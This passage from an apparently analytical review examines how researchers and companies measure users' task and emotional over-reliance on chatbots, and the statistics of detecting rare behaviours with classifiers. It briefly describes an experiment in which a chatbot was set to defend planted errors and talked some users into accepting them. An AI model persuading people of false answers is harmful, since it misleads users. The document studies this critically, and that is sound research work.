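The multiplication is valid only if, among equally distressed people, the text score is unrelated to how much they over-rely. This is a strong assumption. The score might depend on phrases such as "just tell me what to do", which could indicate over-reliance whether or not the user is distressed. It might also depend on how openly people describe their feelings, and people who are more open may also be more likely to seek help from friends.

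Without the assumption, the two correlations hardly restrict the answer. If *a* is the correlation between text and distress, and *b* the correlation between distress and over-reliance, the correlation between text and over-reliance can lie anywhere in the range

a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

For correlations of 0.25 and 0.30, this range runs from −0.85 to almost 1.00, so the text score could predict over-reliance very well, not at all, or in the wrong direction. Multiplying the two correlations also has no clear meaning if one describes differences between people and the other describes changes within a person.

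To settle the question, researchers would need to collect chatbot messages and an independent measure of over-reliance from the same people and compare the two. They would need about 1,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.075.

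## Detecting reliance directly in conversations and interaction logs

A monitor could look for reliance itself rather than measure what users feel. For example, it could look for a user who pastes an answer without editing it, or who asks a chatbot to decide whether to leave a partner. This avoids two weak inferences, from a score to a mental state and from the mental state to over-reliance. Someone still has to decide which recorded behavior counts as over-reliance. For task over-reliance, this requires knowing whether the AI's answer was wrong. Emotional over-reliance is identified either by judging whether a user's dependence is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, or by having the user report it.

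### Planted errors and interaction logs

Liu and colleagues had the strongest criterion because they planted the errors themselves. They recruited 77 people from two universities, who worked on their own computers with the task on one half of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, keystrokes, copying, pasting and pauses. Participants had 15 minutes for each assignment:

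- *Survival quiz.* They ranked 15 items by their importance to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
- *Article summary.* They summarized a 700-word science article. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, for example that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates".
- *Trip plan.* They collected information for a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details ready, such as wrong admission prices.

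If participants objected, the chatbot defended its errors. For the summary and the trip plan, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final work. For the quiz, the score was how much further a person's ranking was from the experts' ranking when they used the chatbot than when they didn't.

These scores are an imperfect measure of the errors people accepted. Someone who writes a very short summary leaves out most of the altered facts without noticing that they were altered, and someone who never asks about museums can't repeat a false admission price.

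Liu and colleagues looked for typical behavior by cutting the logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and using software to group segments with similar sequences of actions. Of the 154 groups, 54 had an average over-reliance score that also held in data reserved for testing, and 18 of these had a significantly high or low score. The researchers summarized these 18 groups as five patterns.

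| Behavior | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip plan | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip plan | Not found | Scrolls through the task before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Returns to it for every item | Reads its answer, then ranks the items alone |
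| Editing | Summary | Scrolls quickly and pastes long passages | Makes small changes in specific places |
| Pausing before a follow-up question | Quiz | Pauses, then types and revises a question | Not found |

The last pattern, found in nine participants, is surprising because these users seemed to have doubts. The group asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant with high over-reliance reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". A monitor that treated such questions as a sign of independent thinking would have misjudged these users. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, and a chatbot that admits mistakes when questioned might produce fewer such cases.

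None of the patterns appeared in all three tasks, so they may not carry over to other kinds of work. Each segment also received the person's score for the whole task, so a minute of careful editing counted as high over-reliance if the person accepted many errors elsewhere in the task. Liu and colleagues point out that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behavior. They had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance, so nobody knows the precision or recall of an alarm based on these patterns.

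Even if an alarm of this kind were reliable, it would only detect unchecked use, which is over-reliance only when the answer is wrong. A person who pasted everything in the trip task was very likely to paste errors, but the same habit would mostly save time with a chatbot that is nearly always right about admission prices. A chatbot company would also see less than the researchers did, because it could log copying from its own page but usually not whether the user later corrects the text in another program.

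### Visible checking and challenging

Transcripts are easier to collect than mouse and keyboard logs. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections of real conversations, one of chats that users had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT chats that users had agreed to contribute.

A language-model rater labeled each user reply. If the chatbot wrote that applications close on Friday, "Where does it say that?" would count as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and simply continuing as accepting. About three quarters of the answer-reply pairs (368,644) qualified for one of these labels because the answer contained something that could be checked and the reply engaged with it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs.

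The data do not show that users relied uncritically on the chatbot in the other 71.3%, because the "accepting" label does not require any sign of agreement. A user who confirms the deadline on the agency's website and then asks the next question gets the same label as one who never thought about it. The data also do not record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. Only 1.3% of the answers included a written-out web address, so many users who wanted to check an answer would have had to ask the chatbot or leave the conversation.

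The analysis also leaves out the last answer in a conversation because no user message follows it, even though that may be the answer the user acts on. Nobody checked which answers were correct, which matters because accepting a correct answer is appropriate reliance, even if the user gave it little thought.

Checking is also weak evidence that a user avoided an error. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the system that may have made the mistake, and may get the kind of reassurance that persuaded some of Liu and colleagues' participants.

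How often users object depends partly on the task. In the most scrutinized tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users checked or challenged the chatbot in at least 71% of pairs. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. The difference may arise because faulty code often produces an error message right away, while a paragraph can be written in many acceptable ways. A user who switches from programming to writing could therefore appear to become less critical. Similarly, a drop in challenges across a platform could mean that users have become complacent or that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

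The labels are only partly validated. One person reviewed 200 replies that the rater had labeled as checking and 200 labeled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. This estimates precision but not recall. If the rater missed a third of the real cases, the share of answers that users checked or challenged would be about 39% instead of 28.7%. Biswas and Lin did not have a second person label the same replies, so it is unclear how consistently people can tell the categories apart.

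### Fourteen behaviors in companion chats

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of emotional over-reliance in chats donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, two apps for talking to chatbots with a personality. They used 44 earlier publications to compile a list of 14 behaviors that coders can recognize in a transcript. Three to five coders labeled each transcript independently, and the researchers kept the labels that most of them chose. The table shows how often each behavior occurred, how well the coders agreed before comparing notes (Krippendorff's alpha), and the F1 score of the best automatic detector.

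| What the user does | Times coded | Transcripts (of 114) | Coder agreement | Best detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares personal matters, such as family trouble | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a friend, a partner or a being with feelings | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Treats the AI's personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Turns to the AI for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
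| Lets the AI judge their feelings or make important personal judgments | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Gets upset when the AI falls out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Picks up a mood from the AI's words | 32 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing the AI or grieves over changes in it | 27 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Describes the AI as part of who they are | 26 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Feels hurt or rejected by the AI | 24 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
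| Calls the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Says the AI makes up for a lack of human contact | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Says the AI reduces their need for other people | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The coders agreed fairly well, with a median agreement of 0.73. They were members of the research team who had practiced on five transcripts, so people with less training might agree less. Their agreement shows that people can recognize the behaviors, but not that the behaviors amount to over-reliance.

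The coders found at least one of the behaviors in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. The typical transcript with any of the behaviors had four such messages.

The two most common behaviors are sharing personal matters and treating the AI as a companion. Nguyen and colleagues consider neither harmful in itself, so the 63.2% is not the share of users who over-rely on AI.

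Four of the behaviors come closest to compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing dependence: letting the AI make personal judgments (13 transcripts), calling it irreplaceable (5), needing other people less (5), and returning despite attempts to stop (1). Depending on how much these overlap, between 13 and 24 of the 114 transcripts (11% to 21%) contained at least one. Even this range may be too high, because a user who once asks an AI whether they are overthinking a problem has not necessarily given up their own judgment. The transcripts also came from companion-app users willing to donate their chats, so the figures are weak evidence about chatbot users in general.

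### Observable harm and role-play

Nguyen and colleagues coded harm separately, using a list of 35 types, and counted it only if the transcript linked it to the AI. A user's sadness about a divorce did not count, but being upset by the AI did. In one case, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He wrote that he felt it wasn't listening.

Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Most transcripts with over-reliance behaviors therefore showed no harm, although a transcript can't show harm that the user never mentions. The most frequent type was negative emotions, followed by "dependency". Dependency and "attachment" are listed as harms but closely resemble some of the 14 behaviors, so the finding that turning to the AI for comfort often occurred together with dependency partly counts the same thing twice. The link with negative emotions is better evidence,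 but the study was not designed to show which came first.

Before coding, the lead researchers read all 155 transcripts and removed 41 that were entirely role-play. That was more than a quarter of the transcripts, so the results of such a study depend heavily on how researchers handle fiction. Some fiction remained because they kept transcripts that mixed role-play with other conversation. One of the 12 cases of harm centers on a fictional breakup between the user and the chatbot, and the jealousy and conflict in it may have been part of the story.

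### What the detectors found and missed

To automate the coding, Nguyen and colleagues gave three openly available language models a definition of each behavior, rules for telling it apart from similar ones, and a message with up to five messages before and after it. They considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 score was at least 0.70 for the behavior and at least 0.80 when averaged over messages with and without the behavior. At least one detector met this standard for 12 of the 14 behaviors.

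The scores in the table are optimistic because each comes from the best of many combinations of model, prompt and settings, chosen on the same messages used to test it. Without the models' reasoning mode, the average across versions was 0.72 for the five most common behaviors and 0.55 for the others. The perfect score for detecting statements that the AI makes up for a lack of human contact is based on seven messages from four transcripts. A larger share of flags would be false in ordinary use, because one in five test messages was a real case, whereas even the most common behavior appeared in under 5% of users' messages.

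No version detected any cases of users saying that they need other people less or that they keep returning despite trying to stop. These are two of the clearest signs of exclusive and compulsive dependence. There were only six examples in total, so the failure may not be a good guide to what the models could do with more data.

Compulsive use is also hard to find in text because the user has to mention having tried to stop. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of their chat histories covered about two and a half hours or less, too short to show someone returning night after night. A chatbot company could see such a pattern in its login records. But login times alone don't show whether someone wants to stop, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining usage records with users' own reports.

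### OpenAI's classifiers and users' own answers

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analyzed emotional use on a much larger scale. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, applied language-model raters to more than 3 million conversations. Their system has 25 classifiers and works in two stages:

1. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence on the chatbot.
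2. Twenty narrower classifiers look for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Each one runs only if a related broad classifier has said yes.

This saves computing power, since most conversations have little emotional content. But if the broad classifiers miss a relevant conversation, the system automatically records a "no" for every related sign.

Six of the narrower classifiers check only the chatbot's messages, for instance for whether it calls the user "honey". Their results could change when the company changes the chatbot's personality, even if users behave as before.

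Long conversations can cause false alarms too. Fang and colleagues' randomized trial applied the same classifiers to each message separately and flagged a conversation if any message tested positive. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, and its errors were independent, this method would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran an additional analysis to adjust for it. On the ordinary ChatGPT platform, the classifiers assessed each conversation as a whole.

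To protect users' privacy, no human read the platform conversations, so nobody compared the labels on those conversations with human judgment. The researchers had tested each classifier only on a small set of internal examples. They describe the results as rough statistics about patterns of use, not precise descriptions of individual conversations.

The researchers compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users who held most of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend generally had a larger share of conversations flagged by the broad classifiers. They also more often expressed affection, attributed human qualities to the chatbot and sought support. The classifiers therefore detect something users themselves would recognize.

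This supports reading the labels as signs of a personal relationship with ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence of over-reliance, because a person can consider a chatbot a friend and still have a full social life. The survey was also voluntary and appeared only on the website, although the study focused on voice mode, which had at first been available only on mobile devices.

### How concentrated emotional use was

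Phang and colleagues looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Emotional use is probably even rarer among ChatGPT users as a whole, because these heavy users triggered every classifier more often than randomly chosen voice users did. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, voice conversations also triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. An average over all users could therefore hide a serious change in a small group.

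The researchers also followed the heavy users over time. Among those active on at least 14 days, most showed little change or a decline in emotional signs, while a small group showed an increase. It is unclear from the data whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the increase.

The randomized trial provides a closer test because it included a questionnaire about emotional dependence. Participants who used ChatGPT longest triggered the classifiers more often and also became more dependent on average. But participants assigned personal topics triggered the classifiers most often, and they ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The assigned topics, such as a treasured memory, produced emotional language. In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about, so emotional talk may be more closely related to dependence than it was in this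 comparison.

### Three measures of companionship

Surveys and chat logs can give very different results about the same kind of use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult US users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat logs containing 464,687 messages. The researchers measured in three ways whether people used the chatbots for companionship.

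| Measure | Share who use chatbots for companionship |
|---|---|
| The person's main reason for use, chosen from a list | 11.8% |
| The person's own description of the relationship | 51.0% |
| At least one companion-like conversation in the donated logs | 92.9% of donors |

The measures give different results partly because their questions differ. The first allowed only one answer, so a person who talked to a chatbot mainly for fun but also saw it as a friend counted as an entertainment user. For the second, participants gave a few keywords and were shown "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of these suggest companionship, which may have encouraged such answers.

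The third measure requires only one companion-like conversation. Donors shared an average of about 20 conversations each. If one conversation in eight were companion-like, and these occurred at random, a person with 20 conversations would have a 93% chance of having at least one. A person can therefore easily meet the third measure without using chatbots mainly for companionship.

The logs also contained a lot of fiction, with romantic role-play in 68.0% of conversations and role-play with dark or illegal themes in 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companion-like talk was part of a story. Nguyen and colleagues would have removed logs that consisted only of such stories, so the two studies could reach different conclusions about the same user.

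The paper reports that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use still had a companion-like conversation, which does not fit its other figures. For 92.9% of all donors to have had one, about 86% would have to have named companionship as their main use, but only 11.8% of all participants did. At least one of these figures is therefore probably wrong or describes a different group.

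A language model classified the conversations from summaries written by another model. Three people judged whether the labels were right and agreed with 93% of them on average. Reviewing a finished label is easier than choosing one independently, so this figure may overstate the accuracy. The review also does not settle whether romantic role-play should count as companionship.

All three measures, though different, were associated with lower well-being when the researchers compared people who used the chatbots equally intensively, so they may capture something in common. But low well-being may lead people to seek companionship, and using a chatbot for company is not the same as depending on it. In the survey data, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, which is another reason not to treat heavy use alone as a warning sign.

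A later survey, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), asked Character.AI users to choose their main purpose for using the service and also to rate how much they used it for each of four purposes. Users who sought both entertainment and company could therefore report both.

### Who donates chat logs

People who donate their conversations differ from those who do not. In the supplement to the published version of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Zhang and colleagues modeled which of their 1,131 participants donated. Each additional unit of willingness to share personal matters with chatbots was associated with 46% higher odds of donating, and each additional unit of well-being with 17% lower odds. Donated logs may therefore contain more personal disclosure and more unhappiness than users' logs overall.

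The effect of heavy use on donation is less clear. According to the results table and its caption, people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to donate, with 43% lower odds per unit of intensity, but the accompanying text describes donors as more intensive users. If the table is right, donated logs underrepresent heavy users, the group most important to study for monitoring. Naming companionship as one's main use made no detectable difference to the odds of donating.

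Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for these differences with a model that first estimates each person's chance of donating. The estimate used age, gender, relationship status and how long people had been on the platform, but not disclosure, intensity or well-being. The correction therefore depends on the model's assumptions about everything the estimate leaves out.

Donors also chose which conversations to share and could delete sensitive passages, so someone embarrassed by a nightly conversation with an AI partner could leave it out. Nguyen and colleagues' data have the same weakness, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate. A company that analyzes its own logs avoids this problem, but it usually does not know how its users would answer a questionnaire. When it asks them, it again depends on volunteers, as OpenAI did.

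### Which studies show over-reliance

The size of these studies matters less than what the researchers compared the records with.

| Study | Criterion | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Planted errors in people's finished work | Task over-reliance, and behavior associated with it |
| *Signals, Evidence, and Context* | One reader's check of positive labels | Visible doubt about answers that may be right or wrong |
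| Nguyen and colleagues | Agreement among trained coders | Talk that resembles emotional over-reliance, with a few more direct signs |
| Phang and colleagues, platform data | Users' survey answers | Emotional talk and a feeling of friendship |
| Phang and colleagues, randomized trial | A questionnaire on emotional dependence | Dependence as users report it, with an inconsistent link to emotional talk |
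| Zhang and colleagues | Users' stated purposes and descriptions | Use for companionship |

Only Liu and colleagues observed people accepting errors, with 77 participants in artificial tasks. The largest study of task reliance has no data on which answers were wrong. A developer could narrow this gap by collecting answers that later prove wrong, such as code that calls a nonexistent function or citations of nonexistent court cases. It could then count how often users object, correct the error or build on it in their next message. This would still miss errors that users notice and correct elsewhere, but it would not count accepting a correct answer as over-reliance.

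The dependence questionnaire in the randomized trial is the closest thing to an independent measure of emotional over-reliance. The coders in Nguyen and colleagues' study judged the same text as the detectors, so their labels cannot show whether a user who calls an AI irreplaceable has actually withdrawn from other people. A company could ask a random sample of users about failed attempts to cut down on their use, time with friends and decisions they no longer make alone. With their consent, it could compare the answers with detector results and login times. It would need to invite many people because serious dependence seems to be rare and the most dependent users may be among the least willing to answer.

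## From classifier output to a rate that can be monitored

A detector labels one message or conversation at a time, but a regulator would want to know how common over-reliance is and whether it is increasing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues asked similar questions about Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, or to make value judgments or take actions that don't fit their values.

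### How Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations

The main sample contained 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 (7.35%) from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three scales measure a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The other four measure "amplifying factors", which may make such distortion more likely.

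| Amplifying factor | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Some stress, but the user copes and has support | Acute distress, a major upheaval or impaired judgment | Acute crisis or immediate danger |
| Attachment | Pleasant routines, with independent self-worth | Strong attachment that replaces other relationships | The user's identity is bound up with the AI |
| Reliance and dependency | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI | Difficulty functioning without the AI | Inability to function without the AI |
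| Authority projection | Treats the AI as an expert on some subjects | Regularly ranks the AI's judgment above their own | Submits to the AI completely |

Opus also summarized relevant conversations, and software grouped similar summaries. This let the researchers study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

Severe ratings were rare. The rate was 0.076% for distortion of beliefs, the most common severe form of distortion, and about 0.3% for vulnerability. The grouped summaries, which suggest how many conversations Opus rated moderate or severe, cover 31,222 conversations for vulnerability (2.1% of the sample), 4,150 for attachment (0.28%), 3,850 for reliance and dependency (0.26%) and 539 for authority projection (0.04%). The true counts may be somewhat higher if the grouping left some conversations out.

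Vulnerability has the highest rate but is the weakest evidence of over-reliance, since a person in crisis may use a chatbot sensibly. The reliance scale comes closest to measuring emotional over-reliance. But Opus classified each conversation separately, so its judgment of whether someone could function without AI rests on a single conversation. The rates also leave out much task over-reliance, such as accepting faulty code, because they exclude purely technical conversations.

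The summaries show some errors in the ratings. The authority scale is meant to identify users who submit to the AI, but in the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations, users wanted the AI to submit to them, for example by demanding that it call them "Master". One group of conversations with moderate vulnerability ratings consisted of role-play about characters in crisis, and it was mostly unclear whether the users themselves were distressed.

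### What the validation tested

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level in 74.3% of cases and was within one level in 96.3%.

Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that picked levels at random would pass 62.5% of the time if all four levels were equally common. A program that always answered "mild" would fail only when the person chose "severe". The test would be easier still in ordinary traffic, where most conversations rate "none". If Opus's ratings are roughly right, a program that always answered "none" would detect no cases but still be within one level for about 98% of conversations on vulnerability and 99.7% on attachment.

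The researchers made their test harder by including extra conversations that an earlier version of the classifiers had rated severe. Choosing conversations this way also makes the test less likely to include cases that the classifiers tend to miss. The researchers do not report how many of the 350 human ratings were "none", so readers can't calculate how well a program that always answers "none" would have done.

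Many of the study's results count conversations rated moderate or severe, so a one-level error that rates a mild case as moderate adds a false case to the total. The validation does not include precision or recall at this threshold. Fifty conversations would also be too few to measure a low false-positive rate (the share of non-cases wrongly flagged). Even if Opus had wrongly flagged none of the 50, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

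Much smaller error rates would matter. If Opus wrongly gave 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations a severe rating for distorted beliefs, this would create about 1,100 false cases, almost as many as the roughly 1,140 cases that make up the reported 0.076%.

The study's confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not this kind of error. For example, signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but the researchers had refined the classifier for these signs on only a handful of real examples.

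The screening step introduces a smaller error. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, Haiku discarded 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for this would raise the rates by about 14%. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than high-precision estimates.

### How rarity lowers precision

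A detector that does well in a test can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, because precision depends on how common the behavior is. In the companion-app chats that Nguyen and colleagues coded, users let the AI judge their feelings or make important personal judgments in 87 of 12,726 messages, or 0.68%. But the researchers tested their detectors on samples in which 20% of messages were real cases.

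Suppose a detector has 93% precision and 93% recall on such a sample. For every 100 real cases and 400 other messages, it flags 93 real cases and 7 others, so its false-positive rate is 7/400, or 1.75%. If its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, 10,000 ordinary messages from these chats would give the following result:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 68 | 64 |
| Other messages | 9,932 | 174 |

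Only 64 of the 238 flagged messages are real cases, so precision falls from 93% to 27%. If the behavior occurred in 0.15% of messages, precision would be about 7%.

The 27% precision estimate may be too low, because the test sample contained an unusually high share of difficult messages. Half of the sample's messages without the behavior showed another sign of emotional over-reliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI, compared with only about 9% of such messages in the full set of chats. If all the detector's false positives came from these difficult messages, its false-positive rate in ordinary use would be about 0.32% and its precision about 67%.

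The best detector Nguyen and colleagues tested for this behavior had no false positives and a recall of 87.1%. This is encouraging, but the test had too few messages to rule out a low false-positive rate. The recall figure fits 27 of 31 real cases, which would imply about 620 other messages across the five test samples. Finding no false positives in 620 messages is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.5%, so precision in ordinary use could be as low as about 55%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating their test results as estimates of precision when the behavior occurs at its natural rate.

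Low precision also distorts the overall rate. The hypothetical detector flags 2.4% of messages, 3.5 times the true share. Averaging over more messages can cancel out random errors in a distress score, but it does not fix this problem, because false positives and missed cases cancel fully only if there are equally many of them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), for example, an AI judge made 8 false positives and missed 16 cases, so its estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points despite 24 errors. When a behavior is rare, there are few cases to miss and many chances for a false positive, so the estimated rate is usually too high.

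### Correcting a rate for known errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests and often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding up the true and false positives. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test correctly leaves unflagged, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity:

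flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For the hypothetical detector, this formula turns the flagged share of 2.4% back into 0.68%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model raters and estimates recall and specificity from human-labeled examples.

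The correction can fail badly if the estimate of specificity is slightly off. Suppose 0.15% of conversations show emotional over-reliance, a classifier has 90% recall, and the company assumes its specificity is 95%. The table shows the rate the company would estimate if the real specificity were slightly different.

| Real specificity | Conversations flagged | Corrected estimate (true rate 0.15%) |
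|---|---|---|
| 94.8% | 5.33% | 0.38% |
| 94.9% | 5.23% | 0.27% |
| 95.0% | 5.13% | 0.15% |
| 95.1% | 5.03% | 0.03% |
| 95.2% | 4.93% | −0.08% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity raises the estimate from 0.15% to 0.27%, and an error of 0.2 points in the other direction produces an impossible negative rate. To measure specificity with a standard error of 0.1 points, people would have to label about 47,500 conversations that don't show the behavior.

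Edwards and colleagues use HIV testing to illustrate the problem. Among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers the estimated rate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data barely narrow down the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

Studies of AI raters have had similar difficulties. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero because the estimate of specificity was based on three examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points. It sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate of 3.2%. This avoids negative rates, but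 a reported zero may only mean that the assumed false-positive rate was too high.

A specificity of 95% would be low for a monitor of rare behavior. If a classifier flags only 0.15% of conversations, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.15%, so its specificity must be at least about 99.85%. Even then, small changes in specificity would matter. If it fell from 99.95% to 99.90%, the flagged share would rise by 0.05 percentage points, a third of 0.15%.

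No correction works if a classifier never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for errors by customer-service software, notes that a near-zero flagged share reveals little when the judge misses most cases. Nguyen and colleagues' detectors missed the only example of compulsive return, so a monitor built on them might report no compulsive use however common it was.

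### Trends when models, users or classifiers change

Constant errors do less damage to a trend than to a single rate. If recall and specificity stay the same, the false positives largely cancel out when an analyst subtracts one month's flagged share from another's:

change in true rate = change in flagged share ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

The signal can still be very small. In the example with 95% specificity, doubling the true rate from 0.15% to 0.30% would raise the flagged share only from 5.13% to 5.26%. A drop in specificity of 0.13 percentage points would have the same effect, so the company could easily mistake one for the other.

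A new rating model or a warmer chatbot could cause such a drop, and so could a popular role-play feature that brings in more fiction resembling real dependence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that estimates of a rater's errors on one AI model can apply to another only if the rater makes the same errors on both. A company would have to test whether it does each time it released a new chatbot.

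A shift in topics can change the rate even if the classifier is perfect. In the December sample, Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

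### The rise in Anthropic's feedback data

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, they used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. They applied the same classifiers to every month's conversations, so a change of classifier could not explain any trend.

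Moderate and severe ratings increased for both distortion potential and the amplifying factors, most sharply around June 2025. Vulnerability ratings rose most, and moderate cases reached about 4% of rated conversations by November. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

In the feedback data, people did use Claude more for personal topics over time, but this can't explain the whole increase because ratings also rose within the six topics with the highest rates. New models may also have contributed, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise. However, a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the increase took several months.

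Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. If so, vulnerability ratings would rise even if users were no worse off. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that users' lives became steadily harder over the period.

The data may also reflect a change in who gives feedback and why. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, and 400 of them (4%) show vulnerability. If the chatbot then gets better at programming and 3,000 complaints about faulty code disappear, the same 400 conversations make up 5.7% of the total. In the real data, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, since users may have become more satisfied for other reasons.

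Longer conversations could also have contributed, because Opus rated everything up to the message the user gave feedback on. Reporting rates separately for short and long conversations would show whether they did.

The rise justifies further investigation, but it does not show that a growing share of users depend on Claude. Monthly random samples of ordinary conversations would remove the bias that comes from counting only users who give feedback. The measured rate could still change if users became more or less willing to disclose their problems.

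### OpenAI's published rates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The table shows the shares of weekly users and of messages with possible signs of three problems.

| Problem | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
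| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But its published figures include anyone who shows signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", and some of these people's lives may not have suffered, so it is unclear how many of the 0.15% meet the stricter definition.

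In each row, one percentage is a share of users and the other is a share of messages. A user counts once however many flagged messages they send, so the share of users can be much higher than the share of messages. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, the figures for emotional reliance imply that a flagged user sends about four flagged messages.

For suicide, the definitions differ too. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other would not give the number of such messages per user.

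The share of users also depends on the time period. If the same people showed signs of emotional reliance every week, 0.15% a week would also be 0.15% a year. If they were different people each week, the yearly figure would be about 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), assuming the same users were active all year. The weekly rate alone doesn't show whether a small group had a lasting problem or a large group each had one bad week.

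OpenAI says it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It gives no precision or recall for these estimates, so nobody outside the company can correct them for the classifier's errors. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that later figures may not be directly comparable. A rate of 0.10% published after a change in definition would not show that emotional reliance had declined.

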